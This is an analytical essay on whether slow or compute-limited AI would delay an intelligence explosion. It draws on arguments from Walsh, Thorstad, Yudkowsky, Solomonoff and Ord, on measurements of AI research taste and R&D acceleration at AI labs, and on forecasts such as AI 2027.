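Speed is of little use without the ability to do the work. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2017) argued that a dog with a much faster brain still wouldn't play chess, because more time to think wouldn't give it the language and abstract ideas that chess requires. Walsh was answering people who expect faster computers to make a human-level machine far cleverer than a person.

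He is right that speed and intelligence are different things, but the dog is a poor model for an AI that can already do research. A physicist who thought ten times faster could do ten years' worth of calculations in one year without becoming cleverer, because the physicist already knows how to do physics.

Walsh's point that speeding up a dog doesn't make it a scientist is also a problem for jpaulson's argument, because by the same reasoning, slowing down a scientist doesn't make them less intelligent. A grandmaster who thought a hundred times more slowly would lose to a beginner on time in a normal game, but would win easily without a clock. In research, a slow AI with much better ideas than people could be worth waiting for.

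The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, doubts that even very capable AI researchers would make progress explode. One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. To get the same result without growing, a team would have needed to think 18 times faster if *p* is 1, but only about four times faster if *p* is 0.5, because in that case most of the extra hiring would have been wasted.

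Thorstad also expects bottlenecks, where one part that is hard to improve holds back everything else. He points out that vast increases in computing power have often brought only modest improvements in what computers can do. These objections apply to fast and slow AI alike. Forethought tested the objection that ideas get harder to find by comparing how quickly AI software improves with how quickly the number of AI researchers grows. It found that software was probably improving faster than research effort, so diminishing returns had not been severe enough to rule out an explosion. That judgement relies on rough data and is weak evidence about what happens when most of the researchers are machines.

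### Whether computing power is the bottleneck

In AI research, the laboratory equipment is mostly chips. Forethought considered what would happen if AI could do all the work of AI researchers but the number of chips stayed the same. Companies could soon run many times more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, so ideas would be plentiful. But they would still have to share the chips for their experiments, and training each new generation of AI could take months.

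A shortage of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, while a long training run delays everything that depends on the finished model. If training takes three months, researchers can get through at most four generations a year, even if their thinking takes no time.

Forethought replies that better software can shorten both. AI researchers work on the efficiency of the programs they use in experiments, which astronomers can't do for their telescopes. OpenAI found that image-recognition programs in 2017 needed one eighteenth as much computing to run as equally good ones in 2012. With the same improvement, the 50 days of experiments in the earlier example would take less than three.

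But AI developers won't necessarily use the savings to shorten experiments. They could use better software to train bigger models, just as neuroscientists used better supercomputers to simulate more neurons. Some ideas work in small models but fail in large ones, so researchers can't do all their testing on small models. Forethought concludes that the bottlenecks would slow progress but might not prevent an intelligence explosion.

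Another way around a shortage of chips is to choose better experiments, a skill researchers call research taste. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) quotes the scenario *AI 2027*, which warned that without research taste, AI research would run into "sharply diminishing returns due to hardware and latency bottlenecks".

### Measuring research taste

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured part of this in *TasteVal*. They wrote eight AI research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model or getting a model to resist malicious prompts. The AI under test proposed each experiment, and a second AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code, so that differences in coding ability wouldn't affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip, within a total of 120 hours.

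They also recruited 24 people with relevant research experience from organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two people attempted each problem, with the same coding AI and limits, after being paid to read up on the field. The best human attempt at each problem became the standard. The score is the chip time the person behind that attempt needed divided by the chip time the AI needed to reach the same result, so an AI that needs 20 hours where the person needs 40 scores 2.

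Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, the highest of 20 models, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for a person, including salary. The best models' scores had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

This test measured skill rather than thinking speed, because the 40 hours covered only the time when the chip was busy. A model could think between experiments without using up any of those hours, and one that wrote half as fast could have got the same score if it still finished within 120 hours. But a very slow model would have failed. If it thought 65 times slower than a person, it would have fitted less than two hours' worth of human thinking into the 120 hours.

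The same experiment gives some support to Greenblatt's formula. Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, keep working between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It began to predict results and to decide beforehand when it would abandon an experiment. Its score rose by about 38%, but the uncertainty was wide enough that there may have been no gain. Writing 200,000 tokens takes about half an hour at Fable 5.2's standard speed, so a fast model can do that much extra thinking while an experiment runs.

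Choosing experiments well is especially valuable to a fast thinker. Suppose an AI needs 2.3 times less experimental time than a person, as Opus 5.5 did. The 50 days of experiments in the 100-day project become about 22. For an AI that thinks ten times faster than a person, the project takes 27 days instead of 55. For one that thinks 65 times slower, it takes 3,272 days instead of 3,300, because nearly all its time goes on thinking.

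Some of the older models were rather like Walsh's dog, because running them faster would mostly have made them get stuck sooner. OpenAI's o1 often couldn't improve much on its first solution and spent the remaining hours adjusting the settings. 21% of GPT-5's attempts improved after the first 30 hours of chip time, compared with 43% for the newer Fable 5.1.

The newer models have limits too. The quality of models' final results, regardless of how much chip time they used, had doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no sign of accelerating. Jaffe and Sherburn examined 540 of the models' solutions and found no genuinely new component in them or in the human solutions. People were better than the models at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest people first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and ignored any gain smaller than that.

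The problems were also easier to check than much of the work at AI companies. When two models weren't told how their solutions would be scored, their results fell by about half, though this could have been chance, since there were only four problems. And TasteVal gave researchers their problems ready-made, so it didn't test whether AI can tell which problems are worth working on.

### Research at Anthropic

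A company's overall rate of progress includes everything that TasteVal left out, but it is much harder to explain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to do so yet. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 of its staff, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and use of AI.

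The main measure was an index that combines many tests of AI ability. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it had risen about 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the researchers had ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation.

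The estimate depends on how the researchers did the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies lowered it to 1.4. The tests cover well-defined tasks, and Anthropic's models are nearing the maximum score on many of them. Anthropic also withheld from publication most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help competitors, so readers can't check that evidence themselves.

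Doubling the pace of overall progress would require a much larger increase in researchers' work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. If each contributes half of the progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

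Finding better methods takes both researchers and experiments. If they matter equally, and computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, then making progress two to three times faster requires the researchers' contribution to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she estimates that the contribution has to rise roughly ten times, though she says the true figure could easily be much higher or lower. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speedup at about 12 times, but people are poor judges of this. In METR's early 2025 experiment, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

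Cotra stresses that this is like each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, rather than each gaining nine colleagues. In the copies-and-speed model with *p* = 0.5, matching a tenfold increase in speed by hiring would take a hundred times as many people. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved it by hiring at all.

The comparison gives the size of the effect but not its cause. A researcher may get ten times as much done because an AI writes code quickly, because twenty copies work at once, or because it spots mistakes the researcher would have missed. METR measured the combined result. Anthropic's staff still played a large part, since AI couldn't yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. The acceleration is therefore good evidence that AI can speed up AI research before it can replace the researchers, but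 not that its thinking speed is the reason.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says METR saw no bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's research from accelerating further, but that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the published report. METR's finding is evidence against the strictest reading of Amdahl's law, in which waiting for experiments would already have cancelled most of the gain, but outsiders can't tell how strong that evidence is without the missing analysis.

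### Research at Google DeepMind

By contrast, Google DeepMind had reported a month earlier that it found no significant speedup in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). The company's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, beat the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

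The two companies used different measures and may use AI in different ways, so both findings could be right. DeepMind's position has also shifted somewhat. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), from The News International, reports that in an interview published at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. A lot can change in a month or two at the current pace, but a remark in an interview is weaker evidence than an index that a company has tracked over time.

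According to DeepMind's report, about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it, which may help explain why so much AI-written code had made so little difference. The model writes its part many times faster than a programmer could type, but then somebody has to read it. If the human part takes a quarter as long as the whole change used to take, even a model that writes instantly can make the work at most four times faster.

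## What a slow start would do to an intelligence explosion

As long as people have to steer and check the work, they limit how much a fast AI can speed up AI research. If AI did all the research, including designing the chips it runs on, each gain in speed would make the next one arrive sooner. The extreme form of this is a speed explosion, a special case of an intelligence explosion in which AIs become faster rather than more intelligent.

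An AI 65 times slower than a person would need more than a century to start an intelligence explosion by itself. But human engineers could bring it up to human speed in about nine years if they kept doubling its speed every 18 months, so on those figures a slow start would delay the explosion without preventing it. However, chips no longer improve in quite that way, and engineers could probably run more copies of a slow AI before they could make it faster.

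### Infinitely many doublings in four years

The best-known version of the argument comes from a 1996 web page by Yudkowsky, which the philosopher David Chalmers quotes in *The Singularity* (2010). Computing speed was then doubling about every two years. Yudkowsky supposed that each doubling takes two years of the researchers' own thinking time, and that AIs take over the research once they think as fast as people. Their first doubling takes two calendar years. After that they think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one calendar year, and the one after that takes six months.

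| Doubling | Calendar time it takes | Total time so far | Speed afterwards, relative to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 years | 2 times |
| 2nd | 1 year | 3 years | 4 times |
| 3rd | 6 months | 3.5 years | 8 times |
| 4th | 3 months | 3.75 years | 16 times |
| 10th | 1.4 days | 4 years less 1.4 days | about 1,000 times |
| 20th | 2 minutes | 4 years less 2 minutes | about a million times |

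Each doubling takes half of the remaining time, so the total approaches four years but never exceeds it. By the end of the fourth year, the AIs would have doubled their speed infinitely many times.

Chalmers named the speed explosion and treated it as logically independent of an intelligence explosion, because he didn't count extra speed as extra intelligence. He thought the two would work well together. If each generation of AI were twice as fast as the last and also 10% more intelligent, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within the same four years. After ten generations, though, the AIs would be a thousand times faster but only 2.6 times as intelligent. He also noted that Yudkowsky's page predicting a singularity by 2021 is now labeled "obsolete", and that Yudkowsky no longer endorses its argument from hardware trends.

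### More machines instead of faster ones

Chalmers traces the idea to Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. But the machines in Solomonoff's model don't think any faster as time goes on. They get cheaper, so there are more of them. He used two equations:

researchers added per year = *R* × *x*

yearly growth rate of *x* = 0.173 × *c*

Here *c* is the size of the computer science community, people and machines combined, and it starts at 1. *x* is the amount of computing power a dollar buys, and *R* is the yearly spending on artificial researchers. The constant 0.173 is set so that *x* doubles every four years if the community stays the same size. A bigger community makes computing cheaper sooner, and cheaper computing lets each dollar of that spending add more artificial researchers to the community.

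If *R* is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as many artificial researchers as there are human ones, and *c* becomes infinite after about 4.6 years. With a tenth of the spending, this takes 11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.5 years. A project that can afford only a hundredth as many machines waits less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the feedback rather than the first purchase.

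Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity, which he took as a sign that the equations break down near that point. He still expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold. He thought the weakest assumption was that the cost of computing would keep falling steadily, because the fall had so far depended on radically new technologies such as the transistor and the integrated circuit.

### What the arithmetic assumes

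Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, later listed the conditions the speed version needs, though he didn't find the scenario "the tiniest bit realistic". The researchers must be software running on the chips they design, and everyone else in the economy, including customers and investors, must run on those chips too. Robots must let them sense and act as fast as they think. Chips must be far from their physical limits, and each doubling must take no more thought than the last.

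He used it to show the difference between researchers who use better computers and researchers who run on them. He guessed that if Intel's engineers had computers from ten years in the future, they would need perhaps 17 months to develop the next generation of chips instead of 18. But researchers who ran on chips would do everything 64 times faster if they were moved to chips six doublings ahead. A problem that would have taken them ten years of thinking would take eight weeks.

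The first assumption to fail is probably the one about building things. In the table, the AIs have two minutes to design, manufacture and install the twentieth generation of chips. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time for one trip round the feedback loop the generation time. He proves that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If the generation time has a minimum above zero, growth may still be very fast, but it stays finite at every date, however much each trip adds.

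Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. A better program for organising a model's work might take seconds to write, but a better training run takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. The quick loops improve only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of improvements while the slow ones are still in progress.

A minimum time for each doubling would keep the AIs' speed from becoming infinite, but the speedup would still be extraordinary. If no doubling can take less than three months, the first four go as before and each later one takes three months. The AIs are then a thousand times faster than people after five and a quarter years, instead of just under four. With a minimum of a year, this takes 11 years.

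In Ord's own guess, which also involves no infinity, progress would begin at the steady pace of human research and speed up as machines took over more of the loop. It would then settle at a much faster steady pace, and finally level off as AI approached some limit on its abilities.

Physical limits would also stop the doublings eventually. Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Palm, said in a remark collected on the LessWrong page *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* that computers designing faster computers might accelerate progress for a while, but that there are limits to how big and fast computers can be. Chalmers and most others who take an intelligence explosion seriously agree, and argue only about how high the limits are. If heat and the speed of light allow a brain-like machine to run between a thousand and a hundred thousand times faster than a brain, its speed could double 10 to 17 times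 from the human level.

### What the minds inside would notice

AIs might not notice a speed explosion. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagined a computer that runs a virtual world with software people living in it. If every upgrade speeds up the people and their surroundings equally, life inside feels the same. They could detect the change only by looking out at the real world, which would seem to slow down until it almost stopped. To anyone watching from outside, the virtual society would become too fast to follow, and Hutter thought it might end up looking like random noise.

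He concluded that a speed explosion isn't necessarily an intelligence explosion. If the thinker speeds up but its surroundings don't, it can think longer about everything it sees. But it sees less in each hour of its own time, and there may be a limit to how much more it can work out from the same information.

The speed is still just as useful to people outside. If a virtual laboratory does a century of mathematics in a week, they have the theorems at the end of that week, even though nobody in the laboratory felt hurried.

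To a slow AI, by contrast, the outside world would seem to move quickly. If engineers released a new generation of chips every 18 months, an AI 65 times slower than a person would experience that interval as about eight days. An AI 2,400 times slower would experience it as five and a half hours, which would leave it little time to study one generation before the next arrived.

### Starting 65 or 2,400 times slower than a person

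By the same arithmetic, a slow AI working alone still needs two years of its own thinking time to double its speed. If it runs 65 times slower than a person, the first doubling takes 130 calendar years, and the whole infinite series of doublings takes 260. At 2,400 times slower, the first doubling takes 4,800 years.

Nobody would wait that long, because human engineers would be improving the hardware too. If they double the AI's speed every 18 months, then

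years until the AI reaches human speed = 1.5 × log<sub>2</sub>(how many times slower than a person it starts)

An AI that starts 64 times slower than a person must double its speed six times to catch up, since 2⁶ = 64. In general, the number of doublings needed is the base-2 logarithm of how many times slower the AI starts.

| Starting speed | First doubling if the AI works alone | Human speed if engineers double its speed every 18 months |
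|---|---|---|
| 5 times slower than a person | 10 years | 3.5 years |
| 65 times slower | 130 years | 9 years |
| 100 times slower | 200 years | 10 years |
| 2,400 times slower | 4,800 years | 17 years |

In the early years, the AI's own work would hardly matter. While it ran 65 times slower than a person, it would add about 1% to the pace at which engineers were already doubling its speed. The four-year countdown could begin once it reached human speed.

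A commenter under *The first AI probably won't be very smart* made the same reply about an AI that already matches a person's speed. If the reply also holds for a slow AI, jpaulson's numbers matter much less. Changing the slowdown from 2,400 to 100 moved jpaulson's date for human-speed AI by only seven years. At that rate, the first AI would have to start about 10<sup>20</sup> times slower than a person to delay that date by a century.

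All of this depends on engineers actually doubling the AI's speed every 18 months, for as long as 17 years.

### Whether faster chips still mean faster thought

jpaulson's answer was that new chips have more cores, not faster ones, and that part is true. As the blog post *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* points out, only software that can run in parallel has gained much from better hardware since clock speeds stopped rising around 2004.

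In Yudkowsky's scenario, a slow AI could be sped up with more processors. A brain is highly parallel, so adding processors can make it run faster until every part has its own. The benchmark results that Senk and colleagues collected partly support this. In 2018, a single GPU simulated a square millimetre of cortex 1.8 times slower than real time, and in 2023 one ran it nearly four times faster than real time. Speed therefore increased 6.7-fold in five years, doubling about every 22 months, though some of the gain came from better software. At that pace, an AI 65 times slower than a person would catch up in 11 years, and one 2,400 times slower in about 20.

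But that piece of cortex fits on one chip. A whole brain would need thousands, and the messages between them would hold it back.

Language models on ordinary GPUs would gain speed more slowly. By Erdil's rule of thumb, doubling a model's speed takes memory eight times as fast. If memory speed doubled every 18 months, a model of fixed size would double its speed only every four and a half years. An AI that began 65 times slower than a person would need 27 years to catch up. This is a pessimistic case, because chips like those from Cerebras avoid much of the problem and language models didn't start out slow.

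Even if better hardware could make an AI think faster, its owners may use it to run a larger model at the same slow speed. Neuroscientists have mostly made a similar choice, using better supercomputers to simulate bigger networks. An AI company would have good reason to do the same with each new generation of chips if the larger model had better ideas.

### Copies before speed

More parallel hardware is easier to use for running extra copies of an AI than for speeding up each copy. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The capacity to run AI agents has grown faster. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026), Epoch AI counted every AI chip sold to date and found a 4.6-fold rise in the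 year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips are better at this work. Epoch AI expects this growth to slow.

Suppose a company can run one copy of an AI that thinks 65 times slower than a person, and the number of copies it can run grows 4.6-fold a year. If research divides perfectly among copies, the company needs 65 to match one person, which takes less than three years. If research divides as poorly as in the earlier case of *p* = 0.5, it needs about 4,200, which takes five and a half years. Either way, the copies together can match a person's work long before a single copy could think at a person's speed.

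At 2.5-fold a year, those times lengthen to about four and a half years and nine years. The nine years is about what the old version of Moore's law would give, because when *p* is 0.5, research output grows with the square root of the number of copies, and the square root of 2.5-fold growth a year is almost exactly a doubling every 18 months. So even if no chip ever made a single AI think faster, the present growth in chip sales would increase AI's total research output about as fast as the old version of Moore's law would.

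That growth depends on money as well as engineering, because companies are buying more chips each year and not only better ones.

### An AI the size of a supercomputer

A slow AI might also need an enormous amount of hardware. If the first one filled a world-class supercomputer, nobody could copy it freely. Loosemore and Goertzel took this objection seriously because they regard the copying of expert AIs as one of the main causes of an intelligence explosion. They thought a massive effort might produce hundreds of supercomputers to run copies, but probably not a million within a couple of years.

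They concluded that a slow start would dampen only the early stages of an intelligence explosion. The number of AI copies would rise each year as hardware got cheaper. Those copies would help design better hardware, and growth would eventually become self-reinforcing.

If the AI is also slow, very little could happen in the early stage. Three hundred supercomputers, each running one mind 65 times slower than a person, would do the work of fewer than five people, even if research could be divided perfectly. Human engineers would have to bring down the cost almost unaided before the explosion could begin. Loosemore and Goertzel could accept that delay, since they would still call it an explosion if AI took a century to become a thousand times more capable than people.

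If the first human-level AI needed unusual hardware and its owners moved cautiously, it might take five years to double its intelligence, which would give governments and companies time to adapt. An AI built from open-source software and ordinary chips might do it in two months.

A copy of the best current AI needs far less hardware than a supercomputer. Epoch AI's estimate of what the world's AI chips could generate at the end of 2025 is equivalent to 10 million to 400 million simultaneous conversations at 50 tokens a second each. Training a leading model takes a huge cluster of chips, but running a copy takes a small fraction of those chips, so a developer that has just finished training a model already owns enough hardware to run many copies.

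### When software arrives last

Like jpaulson's argument, the slow-start calculation assumes that the software is ready when hardware can barely run it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) thought a "literally slow" artificial mind was far-fetched. He expected the software to take many false starts, so that computers would be substantially more powerful than brains by the time it worked. According to Salamon (2011), most AI researchers at the time also suspected that software was the bottleneck.

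Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, argue that how an intelligence explosion unfolds depends on whether hardware or software holds back human-level AI. Sandberg (2010) summarizes the argument in *Why early singularities are softer*. If hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will use about as much computing power as its developers can afford, leaving little for more copies, and the explosion will begin no faster than hardware improves. If software is the limit, hardware will have gone on improving for years past the point where it could run a human-level mind. When the software finally works, its owners can immediately run many copies, or a much faster or bigger version. AI researchers call this surplus of computing power a hardware overhang.

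So an intelligence explosion should be gradual if it starts early and sharp if it starts late. Sandberg found it hard to see how anyone could coherently expect a late, smooth one.

jpaulson's position comes close to that. In the discussion under the post, jpaulson saw no progress towards an efficient algorithm for intelligence, which suggests a long wait for the software, but still expected the first AI to be slow. The two views fit together only if hardware stops improving early, and jpaulson did predict that Moore's law would run out before AI arrived. Twelve years later, hardware is still improving quickly, so that escape has not worked so far.

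A slow AI could also speed up suddenly. It might be slow because its software is wasteful, in which case there would already be a hardware overhang of unknown size. This happened on a small scale in brain simulation when SpiNNaker became 20 times faster within a year, mostly because its engineers made better use of the same kind of chips. Hardware that doubled in speed every 18 months would have taken six and a half years to improve as much. With a similar speedup, an AI that thought 65 times slower than a person would be only about three times slower a year later.

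Sandberg worried about sudden jumps because they leave little time to make an AI safe, and because whoever builds one first gains so much that they may cut corners. He considered developing brain emulation sooner, so that the first human-level minds would arrive while hardware was still the limit. But he noticed that emulation can have an overhang too, if computers improve while neuroscientists are still working out how to emulate a brain. If the first human brain emulation arrives in 2125, the neuroscientists' median guess, the overhang could be enormous.

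There is a decent case that software and hardware advance together. *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* estimates, with about 60% confidence, that the supply of computing power would matter most for how fast AI takes off, and it expects a slow or moderate pace. Machine-learning researchers often name hardware as one of the main limits on their progress. More computing power lets them test more algorithms, so better software tends to follow better hardware. If each improvement in hardware soon brings software that uses it, a large overhang is less likely to build up.

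### What forecasters assume about speed

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known recent forecast of an intelligence explosion, has no slow stage. It describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its best AI, which match the output of 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times their normal speed. By September it runs 300,000 copies of a better model, each thinking roughly 50 times faster than a person and so getting through about a year of thinking every week.

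These assumptions about speed are less extreme than they sound. Claude Fable 5.2 already writes nearly 40 times as fast as a good typist, though that doesn't mean it finishes research 40 times sooner. The forecast also assumes that the 200,000 copies in March make OpenBrain's algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would with human researchers alone, because coding is only part of the work and the company is short of computing power for experiments.

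*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. At that pace, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of falling within 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further. In July, they raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%.

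In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculated from METR's findings at Anthropic that AI had sped up progress there by a factor of about 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

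Their definition of a superhuman AI researcher doesn't include how fast it thinks. AI researchers meet the definition if a company would rather keep them and fire all its human researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. Millions of slow but brilliant copies could meet it, and so could a few thousand fast ones.

They don't predict the date from thinking speed either. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes one of their favoured methods, which starts with how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They take the part of the speedup above 1 and estimate how long it takes to double. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast now, it will make them twice as fast after one doubling and three times as fast after two. They extend the trend until a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones.

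This method would immediately show if AI thought too slowly to be useful, because the engineers would be no faster with it than without it. But the measurements are uncertain. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true acceleration at Anthropic were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues also published the November update in a hurry because they thought the news was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though probably not ones that would change the main conclusions.
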